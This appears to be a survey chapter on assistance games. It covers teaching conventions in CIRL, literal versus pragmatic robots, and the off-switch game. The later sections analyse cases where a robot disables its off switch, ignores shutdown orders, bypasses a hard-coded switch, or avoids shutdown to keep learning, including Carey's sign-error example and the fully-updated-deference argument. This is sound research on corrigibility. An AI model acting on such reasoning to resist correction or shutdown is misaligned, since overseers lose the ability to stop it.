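The coordinator gives both players their rules, so the optimal pair of policies describes what they could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy, though they think the solution might help train people to teach.

The office game shows how mismatched conventions could hurt the players. They could adopt the opposite convention, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". As with the lemon that stood for coffee in the kitchen, each policy is still a best response to the other. The pair earns about 68.28 on average, only a point less than the optimal pair. But if the human uses the ordinary convention and the robot uses the reversed one, they earn about 24.8, less than half of what they would earn if the robot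 ignored the human and always made 50 of each.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some CIRL games have several optimal pairs, in which the robot reads the same behaviour in opposite ways. Computing an optimal pair therefore does not settle how a robot should treat a person who has never heard of that pair. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same point about common-payoff games in general. Treating them as one planner's problem gives the right optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each player will choose. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies players who must learn to coordinate as they play, and proves that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, even a central planner cannot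 efficiently guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best pair's reward.

### Teaching a robot to find its way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of the game, the human steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and acts alone, moving in the same four directions. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each of which depends on the distance from a point that both players know. The weights, together called θ, are each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot always used a standard IRL method, which assumes a noisily rational expert, to look for weights that would explain the features along the human's path.

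An algorithm played the human in two ways. The expert version went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive version chose the path with the highest score on this formula:

score = reward along the path − η × ‖φ(θ) − φ(path)‖²

Here φ(path) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ(θ) is the total the robot would expect from someone with parameters θ. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to bring the two closer. The robot infers θ from these totals, so a path with totals that match φ(θ) leads it to the right θ. On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert visited one and the instructive human visited both.

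They ran both versions on the same 500 random settings of θ for each number of features, and the dissertation gives the average results. *Regret* is the reward the robot loses by acting on the θ it inferred instead of the true one.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Error in the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
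| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching helps far more here than in the office game, because an expert who goes to one spot and stays there reveals little about the rest of the map. With ten features, the instructive path cut regret by almost three quarters but barely improved the robot's estimate of the rewards. The robot presumably learned where the best places were, which is most of what it needed, but not how bad the bad places were.

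These numbers probably overstate the advantage of teaching. The human gave only one demonstration, and a reviewer asked whether that explained the result. Several expert demonstrations from different starting points might well have covered more of the map. Another reviewer wanted an experiment with real data.

### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

In a follow-up, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be, which the parameter β set in the kitchen example. With the human still acting instructively, regret was lowest when the robot assumed a moderate level of noise.

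If the robot assumes that the human moves at random, it learns nothing from any path. If it assumes that the human is perfect, it expects a direct route to the best square. Many values of θ give the same route, so the human can't show the robot which one is true. A robot that expects a few mistakes also expects the time people spend in each area to vary with how much they value it, so a person who cares about a second area can show this by passing through it. A designer who wants a teachable robot therefore has a reason to assume some noise even when the user makes no mistakes.

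### Whether people teach, and whether a robot should count on it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, rather than ones that earn the most reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested a similar idea with people in *Showing versus Doing*. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. On three trials for each of two goals, the second group took a route that made the goal clearer an average of 1.82 times, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

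In their second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or cost points, and demonstrators had to show which were which. Participants who only had to do the task took efficient routes. Demonstrators wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, learned the rewards better from the demonstrators. They thought they were teaching another person, so the study doesn't show whether people would make the same effort for a robot.

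In the office game, the grid simulation and this experiment, teaching helped the learner even though it treated the human as an expert. A robot built to expect teaching can draw the wrong conclusion when the human isn't teaching. In the cooking game, such a robot takes bread as proof that the human wants a sandwich, but someone who wants soup and isn't thinking about the robot may well start with bread.

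Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two mistakes a robot can make about whether a human is teaching. A *literal* robot assumes that the human is simply doing the task, and a *pedagogic* robot assumes that the human is teaching a literal robot. They prove that in any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof compares both pairs with a literal human and a literal robot. Replacing the literal human with a teaching one cannot worsen the result, because the teaching human adapts to the literal robot. Replacing the literal robot with a pedagogic one cannot improve the result, because the literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal human.

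They then ran both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and checked how often each picked the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. In theory the pedagogic robot should come first in that case, and it did in simulations with model teachers.

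Differences among people explain part of this result. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people asked to teach, and the rest behaved more like people doing the task. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal robot. That drop doesn't fully explain the result, so people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. Giving the pedagogic robot a human model that predicted people's moves better did not help. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on robots that are easier for people to teach.

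## Building with blocks when the robot expects to be taught

Milli and Dragan's results favour a robot that takes people's actions at face value. Lazarski and Fisac use a block-building game, small enough to solve by hand, to defend a robot that expects to be taught. An earlier version of their argument appears in *One Step to Alignment* (2026), Lazarski's senior thesis at Princeton.

Someone teaching the idea of "even numbers" with three examples will do better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, though both sets fit. Ho and colleagues use this example to explain *pedagogic* behaviour, in which a person chooses what to do partly for what an observer will learn from it. An observer who expects this and interprets the behaviour accordingly is *pragmatic*, a term borrowed from the study of language. The robot that Milli and Dragan call pedagogic is pragmatic in this sense.

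### Two blocks left to place

A human and a robot take turns placing four blocks, and the human goes first. The human wants either a square, two blocks wide and two high, or an L, three blocks high with a fourth beside the base. The robot knows only that the goal is one of these two shapes. The human doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the robot learns nothing from the first block. The robot puts the second block on top of the first, which works for both shapes.

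Each player now has one block left and can put it at the side of the stack or on top. Both players gain 1 point for each block that fits the human's shape and lose 1 point for each block that doesn't.

| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if the human wants the square | Reward if the human wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

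Lazarski and Fisac describe four levels of reasoning about this choice:

- Level 0, the *literal human*, builds as though alone and chooses at random between equally good moves.
- Level 1, the *literal robot*, assumes that it is watching a literal human, as standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does.
- Level 2, the *teaching human*, predicts how a literal robot would respond to each move and prefers the move with the better result.
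- Level 3, the *pragmatic robot*, assumes that it is watching a teaching human.

Only the pragmatic robot is meant to be built. The other three levels are models it uses to interpret what a real person does.

### The limit on face-value inference

Suppose the human puts a block at the side. A literal human who wants the square always does this, because a block on top would ruin it. One who wants the L needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order, so they start with the side half the time. If the literal robot's belief in the square was b, Bayes' rule raises it to:

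(b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

From b = 0.2, the belief rises to only 1/3. The robot then expects 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67 points from the side and 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 from the top, so it chooses the top and completes an L. If the human puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the L and completes it with a block at the side. A human who wants the square therefore cannot get it, and the same is true for any starting b below 1/3.

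Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. Assuming a more careful human doesn't raise it, because even a perfectly rational literal human who wants the L starts with the side half the time. A block at the side is therefore at most twice as likely if the human wants the square as if they want the L.

The same thing happens whenever an action is best under several goals. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, the literal robot's belief in each of those goals is proportional to the goal's starting probability divided by the number of actions that are best under it. Goals with fewer best actions become more probable relative to the others, but the robot never becomes certain of any of them.

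The ceiling applies to one action at a time. In a longer task, a second action with the same two-to-one ratio would double the odds again, and a literal robot that started at 20 percent would reach 50 percent. But in the block game, the robot has to place the last block after a single observation.

### How the pragmatic robot reads the same block

The teaching human starts from the literal robot's likely responses. Lazarski and Fisac let this imagined robot make mistakes according to the noisily rational rule. With its β at 1 and a starting belief of 0.2, it follows a block at the side with another at the side 34 percent of the time. After a block on top, it correctly adds the side block for an L 88 percent of the time. The human's two moves then have these average rewards:

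| Human's block | If the human wants the square | If the human wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the square still prefers the side, but someone who wants the L now prefers the top, because a block there makes the literal robot certain of the L. When building alone, they had no preference. Each shape now has its own signal, so the pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the square. As the assumed human becomes perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the square rises from 0.2 to 1.

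The pragmatic robot puts its last block at the side whatever the human does, so the human's block determines the shape. The literal robot, starting from the same belief, chooses whichever block will complete an L after the human's move.

The human's preference for the top depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot never made mistakes, it would complete the L after either move. Both moves would then be equally good for either shape, and the pragmatic robot would learn nothing from the human's choice. With the imagined robot's β at 1, the pragmatic robot favours the square as long as it assumes a human β above about 2.7. With the imagined robot's β at 10, it must assume a human β above about 545, because the two moves differ in value by less than 0.003 points. A perfectly rational human would act on that difference, but a real one would hardly notice it. Too much noise is also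 a problem, because a human can't usefully signal to a robot that acts at random.

Lazarski and Fisac computed both robots' beliefs for a range of starting beliefs b and values of β. The literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), so from a starting belief of 1 percent it could not exceed 2 percent. The pragmatic robot's belief approached certainty as the human's β grew, even from that same starting belief. Lazarski and Fisac calculated these results from the model, without human participants or a physical robot.

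### Earlier ways to compute a teaching pair

The four levels truncate a circular dependence that earlier work tried to solve in full. The value of a human's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and a pragmatic robot's interpretation depends on that value. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked backwards from the end of the game and found a point at every step where the two agree, which they call a pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium. They modeled the human as noisily rational, which the original solution to assistance games did not.

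In their example, a human wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. The human does nothing for a turn. A literal robot fails to work out the goal. A pragmatic one reasons that a teaching human who wanted salad would have added spinach, and concludes that they want soup. With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared a teaching human and a pragmatic robot with a literal pair:

| How rational the human is | Literal pair succeeds | Teaching human and pragmatic robot succeed |
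|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the faster exact method of Malik and colleagues took 0.11 seconds and the standard one took 395 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. In their solutions, the human can also signal a goal by doing nothing. In one version of the cooking game, a human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn, and the robot infers that the human doesn't want soup, because someone who did would have started on the tomatoes.

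As in the office game, more than one convention can be an equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious one, which game theorists call a *focal point*. The four-level method has a built-in focal point because it starts with a human who is simply doing the task. Signals then come from small differences in how useful the actions already are.

### When one round is enough

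Lazarski and Fisac prove that their method gives an optimal policy pair if the game is *action-separable*, which requires two things:

- Every goal has its own signal. The teaching human's best actions under one goal are never among their best actions under another.
- Signalling is free. After the signal, a robot that knows the goal can still earn as much for the team as if both players had known the goal from the start.

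The proof is short. The pragmatic robot infers the goal from the signal, so from then on the two players can act like a fully informed team. Because signaling does not reduce their reward, they earn as much as a team that was fully informed from the start. No pair of policies can do better, so each player's policy is a best response to the other's.

The check takes little compute once the values for a fully informed team are known. Its running time grows with the product of the number of goals and both players' numbers of actions. With ten goals and four actions for each player, there are 160 combinations, whereas the coordinator has millions of actions.

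Few of the games in the previous sections would pass. In the kitchen, the tea drinker's lemon is a clear signal but lowers the score by a point. The office game has infinitely many values of θ and only three moves for the human, so some values must share a signal. Even the block game passes only once two blocks are in place, because the first block is the same for both shapes. Adding a third possible shape, such as a tower four blocks high, would make it fail at that point too, since the human would have three shapes to signal with only two moves.

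A game that fails the check may still have a good solution in which people teach, as the kitchen game does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one round of reasoning will find it. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the games in which an action rules out some goals but still fits several.

### If the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan's objection applies to the blocks as well, because a pragmatic robot can read too much into the move of someone who isn't teaching. At b = 0.2, with robots that always choose what looks best to them and perfectly rational humans, the pairs complete the right shape this often:

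| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds an L and is right for the 80 percent who want one. With literal humans, the pragmatic robot is right for everyone who wants the square but only half of those who want the L, because the other half start with the side. The order of the four pairs agrees with Milli and Dragan's theorem. The pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach. If the square's starting probability is 5 percent instead of 20, almost 90 percent of people would have to teach.

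Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the outcome. They add that this counters literal robots' known tendency to be overconfident. The block game supports their claim about control. The people the literal robot fails have no move that would get them a square, while everyone the pragmatic robot fails could have got their L by putting a block on top, and might do so next time.

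In this reply, Lazarski and Fisac measure success by whether people could get what they want if they knew how, whereas Milli and Dragan measure how often people get what they want when the robot is wrong about them. A designer might reasonably prefer the pragmatic robot for someone who will use it every day and the literal robot for someone who will use it once. The reply also goes further than the proof, whose guarantee that every goal is within reach holds only in action-separable games. When Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot *corrigible*, they mean that one action can correct its belief about the goal, not that it would let someone switch it off.

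### Evidence about how people behave

People seem to choose informative actions without being asked to teach. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people play an online game in which one player had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to one room, and the other could help or pass. The first player's useful opening moves tended to rule out more of the other goals than useful moves picked at random. The helpers passed on more than 40 percent of their first turns, probably to wait for more evidence, whereas a pragmatic robot in an action-separable game commits itself after one move.

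Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people, who each cooked with both a pragmatic and a literal virtual robot. The pragmatic robot did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten people preferred it. But the experimenters had told everyone which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, so the study can't show what happens when people don't know. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with both.

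In the simulations, the human's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's. With four recipes, teams with a teaching human made the right meal more than 90 percent of the time on average, even when the human made mistakes. Teams with a literal human succeeded about 70 percent of the time if the human was perfectly rational and 40 percent if not. Even a robot that wrongly assumed the human was literal succeeded every time when the human was a perfectly rational teacher, provided the robot also assumed perfect rationality.

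A robot could instead estimate how likely people are to teach. In the block game, it needs to estimate only ε, the probability that someone who wants the L will start with the side. After seeing a block at the side, its belief that the person wants the square is then b / (b + (1 − b)ε). Setting ε to ½ gives the literal robot's ceiling, and setting it to 0 gives the pragmatic robot's certainty. At b = 0.2, the robot should build the square only if ε is below ¼.

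Most tasks would need a full model of the human instead of this one number. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that a small, maliciously chosen error in such a model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. It also shows that, under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error.

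Better predictions of people's actions did not help Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot. To explain why, they construct a small data set in which one human model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does, yet is worse for inferring goals. A robot learns about the goal from how much an action's probability differs between goals, and a model can predict actions well overall while getting those differences wrong.

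Another option is to teach the person. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 novices gave demonstrations to a robot, some after training through augmented reality. On a block-manipulation task, robots taught by the trained people succeeded 63 percentage points more often than robots taught by the untrained people. Two months later, with no further practice, the trained people still had an advantage of 24 to 39 points on new tasks.

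## The off-switch game and when an agent should defer

Most researchers use *corrigible* more broadly than Lazarski and Fisac do, to describe a machine that lets people switch it off or change it. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist both, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot unsure of its objective has the same reason to resist.

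### The rules

A robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel for someone. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, so U plays the part of θ. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** The robot goes ahead without giving the human a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. Both players receive U.
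- **Switch itself off.** Both players receive 0.
- **Wait.** The robot announces the action and leaves the switch working. The human either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

In this game, deferring means waiting. Soares and co-workers had tried in 2015 to get the same behaviour by adding terms to a robot's reward function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

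### Why waiting never loses

Suppose the human always makes the better choice, allowing the action if U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. Waiting then earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). The robot compares three expected payoffs:

- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]
- acting: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its expected value is never less than E[U] or 0. That is, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), so waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. Its advantage over acting is the expected loss that the human prevents, and its advantage over switching off is the expected gain that the human allows. If the robot gives some probability to both a positive and a negative U, both advantages are greater than zero, and waiting is better than either alternative.

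*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel. The robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, the human has a 60 percent chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Even if the robot puts the value between −10 and 90, and so is 90 percent sure that the human wants the hotel, asking is worth slightly more than booking outright, at 40.5 compared with 40.

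The proof requires the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning rather than a person might switch the robot off, waiting would yield only some fraction of E[U], which can't beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that treats the human as a random part of its environment therefore has no positive reason to leave the switch working. A robot that is already certain of U has no positive reason either. It loses nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human, but any chance of a human mistake makes it prefer to decide alone.

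### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

To see how such cases turn out, suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case:

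- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

| Probability that the action is good (p) | Acting earns | Waiting earns | Waiting beats acting if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

The robot defers when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot's action is right with probability p, and p is at least one half, the robot's best alternative to deferring is to act. It therefore defers when the human's probability of error is below 1 − p, the probability that acting would be wrong. When p is below one half, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, so it defers when the human's probability of error is below p.

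That rule depends on the gain and the loss being the same size. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out what the robot should do for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They treat a fallible human as someone who sometimes maximises U and sometimes minimises it. In their model, waiting beats acting if the harm the human prevents exceeds the benefit the human blocks:

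P(bad) × P(human stops it if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it if good) × average gain

The robot needs only five numbers to choose among its options: the probability that the action is good, the human's reliability when the action is good, the human's reliability when the action is bad, the average gain, and the average loss.

In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, the average gain is 45 and the average loss is 5. Neth finds that the robot should book without asking if the human gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, even though the robot has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. This is because a mistaken refusal loses nine times as much on average as a mistaken booking. If the gain averaged 5 and the loss 45, a robot with the same 10 percent chance of being wrong would ask anyone who answers correctly more than half the time. High stakes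 can therefore make a robot more or less deferential, depending on whether it expects the greater loss from acting or from failing to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and derive:

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(human overrules the robot)

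Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U increases. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. More uncertainty increases σ and so strengthens the reason to wait.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates the human's utilities from the preferences the human communicates. When the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if its estimates include some uncertainty.

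Designers could try to exploit this by making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In the worked example, a robot that always believes p = 0.5 will wait for any human who errs less than half the time. If the true p is 0.99 and the human errs 10 percent of the time, the robot earns 8.9 instead of 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Artificial uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because the robot also became worse at choosing which one to propose.

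### Fully updated deference

In the worked example, learning weakens the robot's reason to wait. At p = 0.6, it will wait for someone who errs 39 percent of the time. If it watches people for a month and reaches p = 0.99, it will overrule anyone who errs more than 1 percent of the time. Critics of assistance games at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

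Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the stronger claim that an AI which expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to three possible objectives and believes that people know which is right. It starts pursuing one, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that this objective is wrong. Say that pursuing the right objective is worth 10, a compromise between the remaining two is worth 5, and shutting down is worth 7 because people would achieve that much on their own. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But if the AI can avoid shutdown, find out which of the two objectives is right and pursue it, it expects to achieve 10.

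In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide, an option their model leaves out.

Making the AI believe that it can never learn more wouldn't help. If people's behaviour revealed nothing about the right objective, the AI would have no reason to defer to them. It would act on the average of the objectives it still considered possible, which, as Russell grants, is equivalent to having one fixed objective.

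An AI that overrules people's mistakes does little harm if it has correctly learned what they want, but it is dangerous if it has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a faulty model of the human leads the robot to believe that p = 0.99 when it is really 0.3, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it acts. It loses 4 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 2.5.

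Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI needs people only until they tell it the colour. The essay also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that an AI with a slightly wrong objective, one that gave people 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, would probably still serve them far better than their own efforts. He also argued that "avoid shutdown and keep observing" is itself an action the AI can propose, so it has a reason to ask about that too unless it is sure the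 action is harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people can currently write down to settle on something far from what they value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but that AI still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

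According to the essay, the central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's argument about asking permission works only if the AI thinks people might have a good reason to object. An AI with a bad enough prior may not think so, and that is when designers would most want a working off switch.

Neth makes a similar point. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify the correct reward function. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over reward functions, and Neth sees no reason to think the correct prior is easier to specify. A robot that won't defer may still take a person's signal into account. With p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, a refusal lowers the robot's confidence in the action only to 84 percent, so it goes ahead anyway.

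Neth also questions two assumptions about the robot's reasoning. The value of waiting follows from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or allows for faults in its own updating. A realistic robot probably should allow for such faults, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.

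### A mistake in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the reason to defer. In its example, a human gives a robot orders, which it may ignore. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 percent of games, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

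The faulty robot values the risky course at either 2 or 54, so it takes that course whatever the human orders. In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the reward is −50. These games lower the average by 2.5 points, and no game can earn more than 2, so no human policy has a positive expected reward.

Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky course. The faulty robot ignores the order to shut down, because it expects 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from stopping. It is still uncertain about θ, but it thinks continuing is good for either value. Under the off-switch theorem, a robot has a positive reason to wait only if it thinks the action might be bad.

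If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe course first and a shutdown second. A working robot earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but stops at the switch and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. This fails if the robot can bypass the switch, because a faulty robot will do so.

Carey tries two ways of removing that incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this also makes a working robot shut down, so nobody benefits from the robot. The second is to give the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch itself.

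Another proposed safeguard has the robot obey for a trial period and defer permanently if its model predicts the human's orders badly. A robot that can't tell two actions apart could pass this test. For example, if it classifies "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, it will appear to predict every order correctly and may carry on indefinitely after the trial.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module with formally verified code, which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The robot would also need some reason to keep the module and none to remove it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) also tries to avoid depending on uncertainty, by constructing goals that give an AI no reason to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

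### When questions cost something

The off-switch game assumes there is no penalty for asking. In the worked example with p = 0.6 and a human who never errs, asking is worth 4 points more than acting, so the robot should ask if the penalty for a question is less than 4 points. At p = 0.99, it should ask only if the penalty is less than 0.1 points. A chat assistant faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to ask its user a question.

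Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug and touching each cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be nearly useless. A better robot sometimes acts without asking, and in the off-switch game that counts as bypassing the human. Such a robot might still stop when told to, so Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

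They also let the game continue for many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is worse than doing nothing, but the other might be valuable and there are 99 rounds left. Its best policy is to ignore the order, do nothing for a round and then propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". The robot can then infer from an order to switch off that neither action is worth doing.

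Longer plans are harder for people to judge, so a robot has more reason to discount people's judgments of them. Freedman and Gleave consider having people approve only plans in which the robot checks in before each small step. But this requires many more questions, and the burden of answering them again gives the robot a reason to act without asking. One reader of their post objected that small steps can also be hard to judge, since nobody could assess a string of bits that a capable AI proposed to send over the internet.

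The disobedient robots in Freedman and Gleave's examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They are much less dangerous than Carey's faulty robot, but unlike Carey's, they have the correct reward model.

### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. But an assistant that has read a thousand lines of code may know things about that code that its user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each player sees only part of the situation. The players still share a payoff, asking the human still doesn't reduce it, the game lasts one round and the human is rational.

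In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

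| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 simply fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the user must decide based on the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so the user agrees. The pair therefore earns (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average.

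With legacy code, both of these decisions are wrong. The user with version 1.0 refuses code that would have worked, and the user with version 2.0 approves code that will fail. Asking about legacy code therefore earns (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5 on average, while running it without asking earns (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. With modern code, both decisions are right. In the optimal policy pair, the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks about modern code, which earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

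The original proof assumes that the human gets max(U, 0) in every case, which requires an informed human. This user instead chooses what is best on average across the cases they can't tell apart. The user's missing information affects the assistant in the same way as an error rate, and with legacy code that rate is 100 percent.

If the assistant can tell the user which kind of code it has, always waiting becomes optimal again. The user then refuses both bad combinations, and the pair earns (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks, or can pass on everything it sees, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant always waits. They also prove that if the human has no useful information that the assistant lacks, or can pass on everything they see, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits.

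### More information, less deference

Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In another version of the file game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

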